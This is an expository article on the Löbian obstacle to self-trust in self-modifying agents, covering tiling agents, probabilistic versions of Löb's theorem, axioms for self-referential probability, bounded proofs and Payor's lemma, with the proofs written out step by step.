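# Probabilistic self-trust as a way around the Löbian obstacle

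## The Löbian obstacle and what a probabilistic answer must show

A reasoner has probabilistic self-trust when it treats its own later opinions as evidence. Its current probability for a claim, given that its future self will assign the claim a probability above p, is at least p. Logicians and researchers on artificial agents became interested in this property because self-trust based on proof, which is stricter, runs into a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If a sufficiently strong formal theory proves "if Q is provable, then Q", it already proves Q. An agent that accepts only what it can prove therefore cannot accept a new claim merely because another agent with the same axioms has proved it.

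This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle, a name that comes from work on machines that rewrite their own programs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled such a machine as an agent that decides whether to build a highly similar agent, which may then build another. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would not choose to replace it in itself or its successors. A successor is any later agent whose choices the present agent must rely on, including its own future self.

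### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory is a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. The theories that matter here also have axioms that a program can recognise. T will stand for Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, or any stronger theory of this kind. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so Kurt Gödel could code them as numbers, which lets arithmetic express facts about proofs. The notation □A abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T".

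Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes the statement "T proves A" from the sentence □A, which are easy to confuse. "T proves A" is a statement made outside the theory, and means that a proof exists. □A is a sentence in the language of T and can appear as a line in a proof. Löb's theorem concerns whether T can prove the implication □A → A.

The box obeys three derivability conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out in a 1939 textbook and Löb later streamlined:

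- D1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3. T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a number codes each proof of A, and T can check this mechanically. For D2, one joins the proof of A → B to the proof of A and adds B as the last line. D3 is D1 stated as a theorem inside T, and proving it takes far more work. The full argument runs to about a dozen pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter on these results.

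### Löb's theorem and its proof

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"), then T proves A. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves that any sentence implies A. So T proves □A → A for exactly the sentences A that it proves.

The proof imitates Curry's paradox, a bogus proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional and its antecedent both hold, so Santa Claus exists. This derives the consequent of S from its antecedent, which proves S. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable". The diagonal lemma, a standard result, gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → A. Each line below is then a theorem of T.

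1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma
2. S → (□S → A), from 1
3. □(S → (□S → A)), from 2 by D1
4. □S → □(□S → A), from 3 by D2
5. □S → (□□S → □A), from 4 by D2
6. □S → □□S, by D3
7. □S → □A, from 5 and 6
8. □A → A, the hypothesis of the theorem
9. □S → A, from 7 and 8
10. S, from 1 and 9
11. □S, from 10 by D1
12. A, from 9 and 11

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence A, true or false. The argument assumes trust only at line 8. It then uses D1 once more, at line 11, where T, having proved S, also proves that S is provable. If A is a contradiction, line 8 amounts to the statement that T is consistent, and the conclusion is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory of this kind is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

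Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting the self-reference in line 1, one of the conditions D1 to D3, or the hypothesis in line 8. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists similar options for logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes agents whose knowledge is true but who do not always know whether they know something. The argument uses nothing about proofs beyond D1 to D3, so the theorem also applies to any other predicate that satisfies those conditions.

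### An agent that wants to build a copy of itself

Suppose an agent reasons in T and follows one rule: take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, where "safe" means that it either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing of importance. The agent considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule, perhaps on faster hardware. It can read the successor's program, so it easily proves

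the successor takes an action b only if □Safe(b).

Its own rule demands more before it may build. It has to prove

the successor takes an action b only if Safe(b).

To get from the first statement to the second, the agent needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T already proves Safe(b). For a harmless action that nobody has analysed yet, the agent would have to prove Safe(b) itself in advance. For a disastrous action, a theory that proved the implication would also prove that the action is safe. So the agent cannot approve the copy, even though the copy reasons exactly as the agent does.

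Weaver (2013) gives a smaller case in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine is allowed to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same system. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns only that A is provable. It still has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. The machine can also be unable to act without an assistant involved, if it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

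Weaver considers a patch that lets □A license whatever A licenses, which settles both of those cases. But the machine might prove only the disjunction "A or □A". This should license the action, since either disjunct would, but the patch doesn't cover it. A bolder patch would define a criterion C(b) that holds if b is safe or if C(b) is itself provable. T then proves □C(b) → C(b) from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves C(b) for every b, and the agent is permitted to do anything. Weaver's own remedy replaces provability with a notion of "assertibility" in a logic without the law of excluded middle. His extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but its axioms leave out the general step from "A is assertible" to A.

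### Why weaker successors are a poor way out

A theory can safely prove that a weaker one is sound. T+1 is T plus every instance of □A → A, where □ means provability in T. These instances express the soundness of T, so an agent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. But each successor must reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. An agent that starts with T+100 can have a hundred generations of successors, and the last, which reasons in T, cannot approve another in this way. Starting from an infinite level does not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting past the finite) ends after finitely many steps.

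The weakening also reduces what the child can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that it is sound proves the general statement. A parent with the stronger theory would therefore build a child that cannot settle a question the parent can, which is odd for an agent that builds successors to improve on itself.

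Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found logical constructions that let agents trust their successors without each successor being weaker than the last. One uses an infinite sequence of theories, each with axioms that certify the next, subject to a condition that T can verify for each number separately but not for all numbers together. The sequence is consistent, but an agent that starts from Peano arithmetic with a condition about standard set theory ends up believing that set theory is inconsistent, which is an undesirable belief.

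Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that the agent be able to trust its successor without predicting the successor's particular choices. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. It rules out avoiding the obstacle by working out every action the successor will take and checking each for safety. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a parent that could check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know the successor's actions, so the successor would be no smarter. Trust has to rest on something more abstract. For example, Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that people could conclude the chess computer Deep Blue was playing to win from the way it searched through possible games, without foreseeing its moves. In the formal version, the agent may prove things about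 "every action the successor takes", but its proofs must not depend on knowing which action that will be.

### Uncertainty about what logic has already settled

Everything so far assumes that the agent wants certainty, but few reasoners get it, even about matters that involve no chance. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it may leave. Someone who does not know which machine is inside has ordinary uncertainty about where the ball will come out, but even someone with the complete blueprint may be unable to say, because working it out takes too long. The second person has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic or computation settles but the reasoner has not worked out. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences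 of each hypothesis.

The usual first step is to assign probabilities to sentences. Such a distribution is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms and gives every logical truth probability 1. A reasoner with limited deductive power can only approximate a coherent distribution.

Replacing proof with probability is attractive for an agent that has to judge a successor. Instead of establishing that whatever the successor proves is true, the agent needs only something like "if my successor becomes confident of A, then A is very probably true", which is about what a sensible person would say of a competent colleague. Line 8 of Löb's argument requires an implication without exceptions, and the later lines use it in that form. If each step introduces a little doubt, the argument may no longer reach A. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong, who formulated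 a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem in 2013, with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but adds that he did not turn this into a positive result about tiling. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) expresses a similar hope for estimators that weigh informal arguments rather than proofs. Such an estimator might trust itself in the sense that learning that a good argument exists shifts its estimate before anyone produces the argument. At the time, there was no worked-out estimator to test this on.

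Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics in a straightforward way. Löb's theorem assumes little about provability, so its twelve-line proof also works for "has probability 1" if that predicate satisfies D1 to D3. A probabilistic answer must therefore show which line of the proof fails. More recently, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes probabilistic reflection as only a partial way around the obstacle, and accepts only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

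### The liar returns

A reasoner that trusts its own future probabilities must be able to form sentences about them, and some of those sentences will refer to themselves. The classic example of self-reference is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Alfred Tarski turned this puzzle into a theorem. As *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states it, there is no arithmetical formula True(x) that, for every arithmetical sentence, holds of the sentence's code exactly when the sentence is true.

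Löb's theorem also implies that T is inconsistent if it has a predicate W and proves W(A) ↔ A for every sentence A in its language. W would satisfy the three derivability conditions, and T would prove W(A) → A for every A, so by Löb's theorem T would prove every sentence. As Weaver points out, this is why giving the proof-bound agent a truth predicate does not remove the obstacle. A predicate that applies to every sentence of the enlarged theory makes that theory inconsistent, while one restricted to the original theory does not cover proofs that use the new predicate.

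A version of the liar paradox arises for probabilities. Let R be the sentence "the probability I assign to R is less than one half", and suppose that the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it cannot consistently assign R any probability. If it gives R less than one half, it is certain that R is true and ought to give it probability 1. If it gives R one half or more, it is certain that R is false and ought to give it probability 0. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a reasoner can avoid the contradiction if its knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly inexact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, presented this as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

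### Six tests for an answer

A probabilistic answer must avoid the twelve-line argument above and also give the agent what it wanted when it set out to build a successor. This amounts to six requirements.

1. Trust alone forces no belief. With proofs, an agent that trusts itself about A is thereby committed to A. The replacement has to leave room for doubt. *Logical Induction* (2016) illustrates what this could look like: asked how likely a claim is, on the supposition that it will later rate the claim above 95 per cent, a reasoner answers at least 0.95, even if it currently thinks the claim unlikely.

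2. The successor is not weaker. It may use the same axioms and the same methods as its parent, or better ones, and no finite stock of trust runs down from one generation to the next.

3. The successor's choices need not be predictable. This is the Vingean principle again, and it rules out any theorem in which the agent computes the successor's whole course of action beforehand.

4. The system exists and is computable. Reasonable-sounding wishes can fail on the first count. Weaver discusses the wish that whenever T proves "for every n, A(n) is provable", it should also prove "for every n, A(n)". Take A(n) to be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". T can show that every instance is provable: either n codes no such proof, and a calculation confirms it, or n does, and then T proves everything. A theory that granted the wish would go on to prove its own consistency, and so would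 be inconsistent. As for computability, Soares and Fallenstein cite a prior over logical sentences that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined in 2013 and that, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed, no program can even approximate.

5. Trust in beliefs yields trust in actions. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another when it does not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. An agent might regard its successor's forecasts as excellent and still want to rewrite the part that decides what to do about them, so the step from one kind of trust to the other needs its own proof.

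6. The trust is not misplaced on endless tasks. An agent that can always leave a job to a later self, which can do the same, may be confident on every day that the job will get done, although no day ever comes on which anyone does it.

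## Checking whether Löb's argument survives when proof becomes high probability

A system can trust its own reasoning with less than full certainty only if Löb's theorem has no exact counterpart for probabilities. Armstrong formulated a candidate in 2013: if a system proves "if Q has probability at least 1 − a, then Q", for some a below 1, then it proves Q. He replaced provability with high probability in Löb's proof, found the step that fails, and gave a sentence for which the candidate is false.

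### The derivability conditions with tolerances

Let P(A) be the probability that the system assigns to A. The system's own language has a symbol for P, so its sentences can mention these probabilities. From here on □ₐA means "P(A) ≥ 1 − a", so the claim is stronger when a is smaller.

Armstrong's companion note, *Logic in the language of probability*, explains why probability can stand in for proof at all. Take a logic whose only rule is modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B. Rewrite A as P(A) = 1, and A → B as P(B|A) = 1. Modus ponens becomes the rule that these two equations give P(B) = 1, and the result is the old logic in new notation. The notation also has room for numbers below 1, so the three derivability conditions can take on small tolerances:

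- D1. If the system proves A, it proves □ₐA for every a above 0.
- D2. The system proves □ₐ(A → B) → (□ₜA → □ₐ₊ₜB).
- D3. The system proves □ₐA → □ₜ□ₐ₊ₛA for all positive s and t.

In D2, if A → B fails with probability at most a and A fails with probability at most t, then B fails with probability at most a + t. B therefore holds with probability at least 1 − a − t. This bound is slightly weaker than (1 − a)(1 − t), which comes from multiplying the lower bounds for A → B and A, but it is enough for the proof.

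D3 has two tolerances, t and s. The tolerance t allows the system to be slightly less than certain of the statement about itself, and s allows that statement to be slightly weaker than the truth. For example, a system that gives A a probability of 97 per cent may be nearly certain only that it gives A at least 96 per cent. The tolerance s can be as small as one likes, but there is a separate axiom for each value. If the system could combine these axioms into one belief about every positive s, this tolerance would vanish, because a number that is at least 1 − a − s for every positive s is at least 1 − a.

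### Where the proof stops

Suppose the system proves "if P(Q) is at least 95 per cent, then Q". With the indices as percentages, this is □₅Q → Q. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L equivalent to □₄L → Q, and the system proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□₄L → Q), by the diagonal lemma
2. □₁(L → (□₄L → Q)), from 1 by D1
3. □₃L → □₄(□₄L → Q), from 2 by D2
4. □₃L → (□₁□₄L → □₅Q), from 3 by D2
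5. □₃L → □₁□₄L, by D3 with a slack of 1
6. □₃L → □₅Q, from 4 and 5
7. □₅Q → Q, the hypothesis
8. □₃L → Q, from 6 and 7

In Löb's original proof, the line reached at this point is the self-referential sentence itself. In the probabilistic version, line 8 means "if P(L) is at least 97 per cent, then Q", while L means "if P(L) is at least 96 per cent, then Q". L is the stronger claim because it also applies when P(L) is, say, 96.5 per cent. So L does not follow from line 8, and the proof cannot continue.

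Reducing the slack narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If there were no slack, and the tolerances in lines 2 and 5 were cut to half a per cent each, the same steps would give □₄L → Q, which is L. D1 would then give □₄L, and Q would follow.

Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, applied the argument to the distribution that Christiano and colleagues constructed, and it failed at the same step. That distribution is certain of every true strict inequality about its own probabilities, such as P(A) > 0.9, but it may fail to recognise a bound that it meets exactly. Maurmann's version of L was "if P(L) > 0, then it is certain that Santa Claus exists". The argument shows that this conditional is true of the distribution. But it is equivalent to "P(L) = 0 or P(Santa Claus exists) = 1", which would take infinite precision to recognise. A distribution with any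 doubt about Santa Claus therefore gives L probability 0, even though L is true. Swapping > for ≥ in various places does not fix the argument, because each swap loses a little precision and the argument works only if none is lost.

Löb's theorem still holds when D3 is weakened in other ways. In *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi (2025) proves it for provability predicates that satisfy D1, D2 and, in place of D3, only a later link of the chain, such as □□A → □□□A. So incomplete self-knowledge alone does not let a system avoid the theorem, and Armstrong's version avoids it because its self-knowledge is inexact.

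### A contradiction the system can safely trust itself about

A proof that stops may have a repair, so Armstrong also looked for a case in which the probabilistic theorem is false. He added one assumption, that the system proves P(A) + P(¬A) = 1 for every sentence A. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then:

1. The system proves ¬F, which is a logical truth.
2. By D1 it proves that P(¬F) is at least 0.99.
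3. By the sum rule it proves that P(F) is at most 0.01.
4. It therefore refutes "P(F) is at least 0.95".
5. A false statement implies anything, so it proves "if P(F) is at least 0.95, then F".

The last line is the hypothesis of the probabilistic theorem. If the theorem held, the system would prove F, but it has already proved ¬F. The steps work for any threshold above zero, because D1 puts P(¬F) as close to 1 as needed.

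Proof-based reasoners cannot take step 4. Peano arithmetic also proves ¬F, but to refute "F is provable" it would have to prove its own consistency. With probabilities, the sum rule makes the step possible because it implies that a sentence and its negation never both have probability 0.95. The corresponding claim about proofs is that a sentence and its negation are never both provable. Kurahashi shows that even conditions weaker than D1 to D3 prevent a consistent theory from proving every instance of that claim.

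The counterexample works only if the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including F. When a reader asked about this in 2013, the best available answer was the existence proof by Christiano and colleagues. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) have since given a short list of axioms for a probability symbol that applies to sentences about itself. All five steps hold under these axioms, which include the sum rule and a rule that theorems have probability 1. The paper also proves that the axioms are consistent.

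### Exact self-knowledge is inconsistent

Armstrong combines the two results into a corollary. Löb's proof works when the slack is zero, and the sum rule makes its hypothesis hold for F. A system with both would prove F, so no consistent system of this kind can have slack-free self-knowledge and also know that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The contradiction follows even if the system knows only that they sum to something arbitrarily close to 1.

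Cieśliński and colleagues prove the case with no tolerances, where the extra axiom is "if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1". Let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1", and suppose that P(λ) = 1. By the axiom, the statement "P(λ) = 1" has probability 1. That statement implies ¬λ, so ¬λ also has probability 1, which is impossible because the probabilities of λ and ¬λ must sum to 1. The system therefore proves that P(λ) is not 1. But this is equivalent to λ, so λ is a theorem and has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

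The last step applies D1 to a statement that the system derived from its self-knowledge. The contradiction therefore arises only if the system can use exact self-knowledge as an axiom in its reasoning. Cieśliński and colleagues note that exact self-knowledge might still be true in some models of their theory without being an axiom. They also show that the converse axiom, "if 'P(A) = 1' has probability 1, then P(A) = 1", causes no contradiction.

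It seems better to keep the sum rule and accept the slack. Without the rule, a system could not infer that confidence in A counts against ¬A, whereas a slack of one part in a million does almost no harm. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* reports that a distribution with this kind of inexact self-knowledge can be certain of its own coherence. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) allows a different kind of inexactness, in which some sentences have only a range of probabilities.

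### The version Armstrong left open

His counterexample does not cover the limiting case, in which any probability above zero implies truth. The theorem would then be that if a system proves "if P(A) > 0, then A", it proves A. F would refute this only if the system could prove that P(F) is exactly 0. Armstrong's D1 lets it prove only that P(F) is below 0.01, below 0.001 and so on, one bound at a time.

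He considered this version harmless. If the system has access to P only through a very close approximation, then "P(A) > 0" is almost always true, so it is no surprise that a sentence that follows from it is also true. Trust between agents never requires such an implication either, since nobody wants to believe whatever a colleague considers barely possible. Under the axioms of Cieśliński and colleagues, even this version fails, because theorems have probability exactly 1 and the system proves P(F) = 0.

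### What a reasoner 99 per cent sure of itself may believe

An earlier post, *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, describes a self-modifying AI that could save energy by replacing its deduction engine with a pseudo-random one. Since Löb's theorem keeps the engine from certifying its own conclusions, the post asks what changes if the AI is only 99 per cent confident of its own correctness. Armstrong's analysis partly answers this question.

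The post uses calibration to make the question precise. Let S1 be "at time T, I believe A with probability p", and let S2 be "S1 holds, and A is true". A reasoner that considers itself perfectly calibrated gives S2 exactly p times the probability of S1. If p = 1, the reasoner is certain that if it is certain of A, then A is true, and the post tentatively suggests that Löb's argument would then make it certain of A. The 99 per cent version lets this factor be anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01. The post leaves open whether this version leads to contradictions and whether it would be enough for the AI to keep its engine running.

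One commenter thought the AI needs no self-trust, because it can deduce that random answers lead to bad choices and so keep its engine. Someone replied with an example in which the AI chooses between two boxes, and its engine finds that box A holds a nickel and box B means death. Calling the engine useful for this choice means asserting that if the engine concludes A is better, then A is better. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this would conclude that A is better without examining the boxes. The reply added that refusing to believe anything with probability 1 may be enough to avoid the difficulty. The first commenter still didn't see why the AI can simply deduce consequences when choosing a box but must first certify its engine when choosing whether to deduce, and the thread ended without resolving this. Another commenter pointed out that errors correlate. Someone who overrates one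 piece of evidence for a claim will probably overrate the next, and may end up with what looks like overwhelming support, even if they are calibrated to within a percentage point on each separate claim.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that no consistent extension of their axioms includes perfect calibration about one's own current probabilities. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P(λ) is below 1". Conditional on P(λ) = 1, λ is false and has probability 0, but calibration requires probability 1. The conflict is avoided only if "P(λ) = 1" has probability 0. But that statement is equivalent to ¬λ, so λ has probability 1. The system has now proved "P(λ) = 1" and must give it probability 1 as well, which is a contradiction. They add that calibration about future beliefs has the same problem, since an agent may learn nothing in the meantime and so keep the same probabilities.

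The 99 per cent version fails in the same way for present beliefs, because it requires a conditional probability of at least 0.99 and the actual value is 0. Allowing some beliefs to be wrong does not help a reasoner that can read its own probabilities exactly. The tolerance has to apply to how accurately it reads them, as in Armstrong's D3.

### From a failed obstruction to an agent

Armstrong's result removes an argument that trust is impossible, but it provides very little trust. The system's trust about F is vacuous, because the condition "P(F) is at least 0.95" never holds. An agent needs trust about claims that are still open. For those claims, it should not even want "if P(Q) is at least 0.95, then Q", since about one such claim in twenty should be false. Whether any system can trust its successor's opinions in the looser, probabilistic sense is a separate question.

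One reader asked Armstrong whether, with the obstacle gone, it would be hard to define an AI that modifies itself without weakening its axioms. He replied that this was "pretty much done", because an agent can trust its future copies probabilistically, but that it would take a P that is both defined and computable, which he called "not a trivial task". *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, asks for more. It says the obstacle is not resolved, and calls for both a computable version of the theory and a walkthrough for a self-modifying agent that uses it. The walkthrough is needed too, because a computable P would still leave open whether an agent that relies on it tiles. Even computability has been hard to achieve. The distribution in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* is computable only with a halting oracle, an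 imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

Probability also helps less when the successor works by proof. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their axioms proves "if A is provable in this system, then P(A) = 1" for every A. If a system did, then in the case A = F, where it already proves P(F) = 0, it would prove that F is not provable, and hence that the system is consistent. The same argument applies if "P(A) = 1" is replaced with "P(A) is at least 0.01". An agent can at most consider it likely that its proofs are reliable. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent system could prove that A has probability 1 given that A is provable, whenever that condition has positive probability.

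The failure of Löb's theorem also has a drawback, because some results about cooperation between agents depend on the theorem. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* describes the removal of the obstacle to probabilistic self-trust as a good thing, but notes that these results do not carry over directly to agents who reason with probabilities.

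## Bounded proofs and Payor's lemma, where Löb-style arguments survive

Armstrong's version of Löb's theorem fails because the system knows its own probabilities only approximately. Real agents also have limited time, so they can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Löb's theorem still has a counterpart for proofs within such a limit. A related result, Payor's lemma, holds even for probabilities.

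### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

From here on, □ₖA means "A has a proof in T of at most k symbols". An agent that looks only for such proofs can often show that a short proof of A would make A true, for instance because it would find the proof and act on it. It cannot show the same for proofs of every length, which is what Löb's theorem requires. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, the researcher Andrew Critch raised the possibility that Löb's theorem matters only for reasoners with unlimited resources, just as only a fractal image of infinite precision can contain smaller copies of itself. People he knew expected bounded agents to behave like unbounded ones, but he had seen no satisfactory proof and wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he was a little suspicious.

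He then proved it himself, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k, and suppose that for some number k₁

T proves: for every k above k₁, □ₖp[k] → p[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂.

Critch assumed four things about the proof system. It can express every computable function, it can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, and it allows abbreviations. The fourth assumption, a bounded form of D3, is that if A has a proof of ℓ symbols, then the system can prove that A has such a proof, in a length at most proportional to ℓ. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this last assumption with a theorem for a concrete system, Peano arithmetic with two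 extra constants. They proved that the length of the checking proof is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This bound is much looser than Critch's, but it is enough because the argument checks only proofs whose length is a power of log k, and the checking proofs for those are far shorter than k symbols once k is large. The proof assistant Lean verified the whole development, and the checking bound takes up about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines.

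The bounded argument also incurs a loss at each step, because the proofs get longer. But when T checks a proof of ℓ symbols, it establishes that the length is exactly ℓ. This takes a longer calculation, which a larger k allows. In Armstrong's setting, the system has only imprecise information about its own probabilities, and no choice of thresholds compensates for that.

Critch applied the theorem to programs that read each other's code. Suppose two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Let p[k] be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates,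 so T proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k. By the theorem, both copies find a proof and cooperate once k is large enough. The theorem can equally produce bad outcomes. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell consider the opposite program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Surprisingly, this program finds such a proof about its own copy and defects.

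The Löbian obstacle therefore remains for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose the successor searches for proofs of at most k symbols that an action is safe, and the parent has a single argument, valid for every k, that such a proof would guarantee safety. By the theorem, the successor will find a proof once k is large enough. But a sound theory cannot prove that a dangerous action is safe, so the parent cannot have such an argument if the action is dangerous.

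The parent could settle for trusting proofs up to one fixed length. For a fixed k and a fixed claim A, T always proves □ₖA → A. If A has a proof within k symbols, T can prove A, and if it doesn't, T can confirm this with a finite search. But proving that the search failed can take more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches up to k symbols for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists, because finding one would make the program cooperate. The program therefore defects, but proving that it does takes more than k symbols.

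A parent should at least be able to show that its successor will not prove a contradiction. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák found that any proof that T cannot prove a contradiction in n symbols or fewer must itself have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. A parent with the same limit on proof length as its successor therefore cannot count on being able to prove even this.

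### Payor's lemma

In February 2023 Critch published a lemma by James Payor in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. With □ again meaning provability by a proof of any length, the lemma is:

If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

Löb's theorem starts from "if x is provable, then x", while Payor's lemma starts from "if it is provable that x follows from its own provability, then x". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x expresses that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. This can fail, since a formal verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. The lemma's hypothesis is that everyone cooperates if the group can verify that it is trustworthy.

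The proof has six lines, each a theorem of T:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by D1 and D2
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), from 4 by D1
6. x, from 3 and 5

Löb's proof also needs D3 and a self-referential sentence from the diagonal lemma. Payor's proof uses neither. Avoiding D3 matters for probabilities because D3 requires exact self-knowledge.

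A reader of Critch's post gave another proof using possible worlds, where □A holds in a world if A holds in every world accessible from it. Suppose the hypothesis holds in every world but x fails in some world u. Then □(□x → x) also fails in u, so □x holds and x fails in some world v accessible from u. Since x fails in v, by the same reasoning x fails in some world accessible from v. But □x holds in v, so x holds in every world accessible from v, a contradiction. The argument works for any accessibility relation.

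### The lemma for probabilities

Demski carried the lemma over to probabilities in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, published in March 2023. Fix a number c strictly between 0 and 1, and let B(s) be the sentence "P(s) > c". His proof needs two rules:

- If the system proves a, it proves P(a) = 1.
- If the system proves a → b, it proves P(a) ≤ P(b).

By the first rule, if the system proves s, it proves B(s), since 1 is greater than c. This is D1 for B. By the second rule, if the system proves x → y, it proves B(x) → B(y), because P(y) is at least P(x) and so exceeds c whenever P(x) does. Demski calls this weak distributivity.

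Now suppose that the system proves B(B(x) → x) → x. The proof that it also proves x goes as follows:

1. x → (B(x) → x), a tautology
2. B(x) → B(B(x) → x), from 1 by weak distributivity
3. B(B(x) → x) → x, the hypothesis
4. B(x) → x, from 2 and 3
5. B(B(x) → x), from 4 by the first rule
6. x, from 3 and 5

No step of the proof lowers the probability, so the threshold c stays the same throughout. The full rule D2 would not allow this, because the doubts about a → b and about a add up. If both have a probability above c, all that follows is that P(b) is above 2c − 1, which is only 90 per cent when c is 95 per cent. Weak distributivity avoids this loss because it applies only when the system has proved a → b, so the only doubt is about a.

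Löb's original proof uses D2 twice. At line 4 it applies D2 to an implication that T has proved, so the weak form would be enough. The weak form does not cover line 5, where the proof applies D2 to □S → A, which T has not proved at that stage.

Payor's lemma does not bring the Löbian obstacle back for probabilistic agents, because its hypothesis is stronger than self-trust. If F is a contradiction, a system with the sum rule proves B(F) → F, as in Armstrong's counterexample, and so proves B(B(F) → F) by the first rule. If it also proved the lemma's hypothesis for F, it would prove F. So no such system can consistently accept the hypothesis for every sentence. But an agent can trust its own judgement without accepting the hypothesis, because being confident that its opinion of x is reliable gives it no reason to conclude that x is true.

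### Whether the axioms are consistent

Demski considered his proof provisional because he was unsure about the axioms. The two rules are consistent, since a system can satisfy them by giving every sentence probability 1, but such a system is useless because it gives contradictions probability 1 too. He therefore proposed two more axioms: if the system refutes a, it proves P(a) = 0; and P(a) + P(b) = P(a ∧ b) + P(a ∨ b). He did not know whether all four were consistent together. The system reasons about P, and P assigns probabilities to the system's own sentences, which allows liar sentences about probability. Earlier work by Christiano and colleagues did not settle the question of consistency, because it dealt with what a system can know about the values of its probabilities, whereas Demski needed the system to know which rules those probabilities obey.

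Demski's four axioms are consistent because they follow from a consistent theory that Cieśliński and colleagues had published a year earlier. That theory includes two of the axioms, the rule that theorems have probability 1 and the addition law, and implies the other two. A refuted sentence gets probability 0 because P(¬a) = 1 − P(a). Cieśliński and colleagues also prove that if a → b has probability 1, then P(b) is at least P(a), which together with the rule for theorems gives Demski's second rule. However, their consistency proof uses a model in which every sentence has probability 0 or 1, so it gives no example of a reasoner with intermediate degrees of belief.

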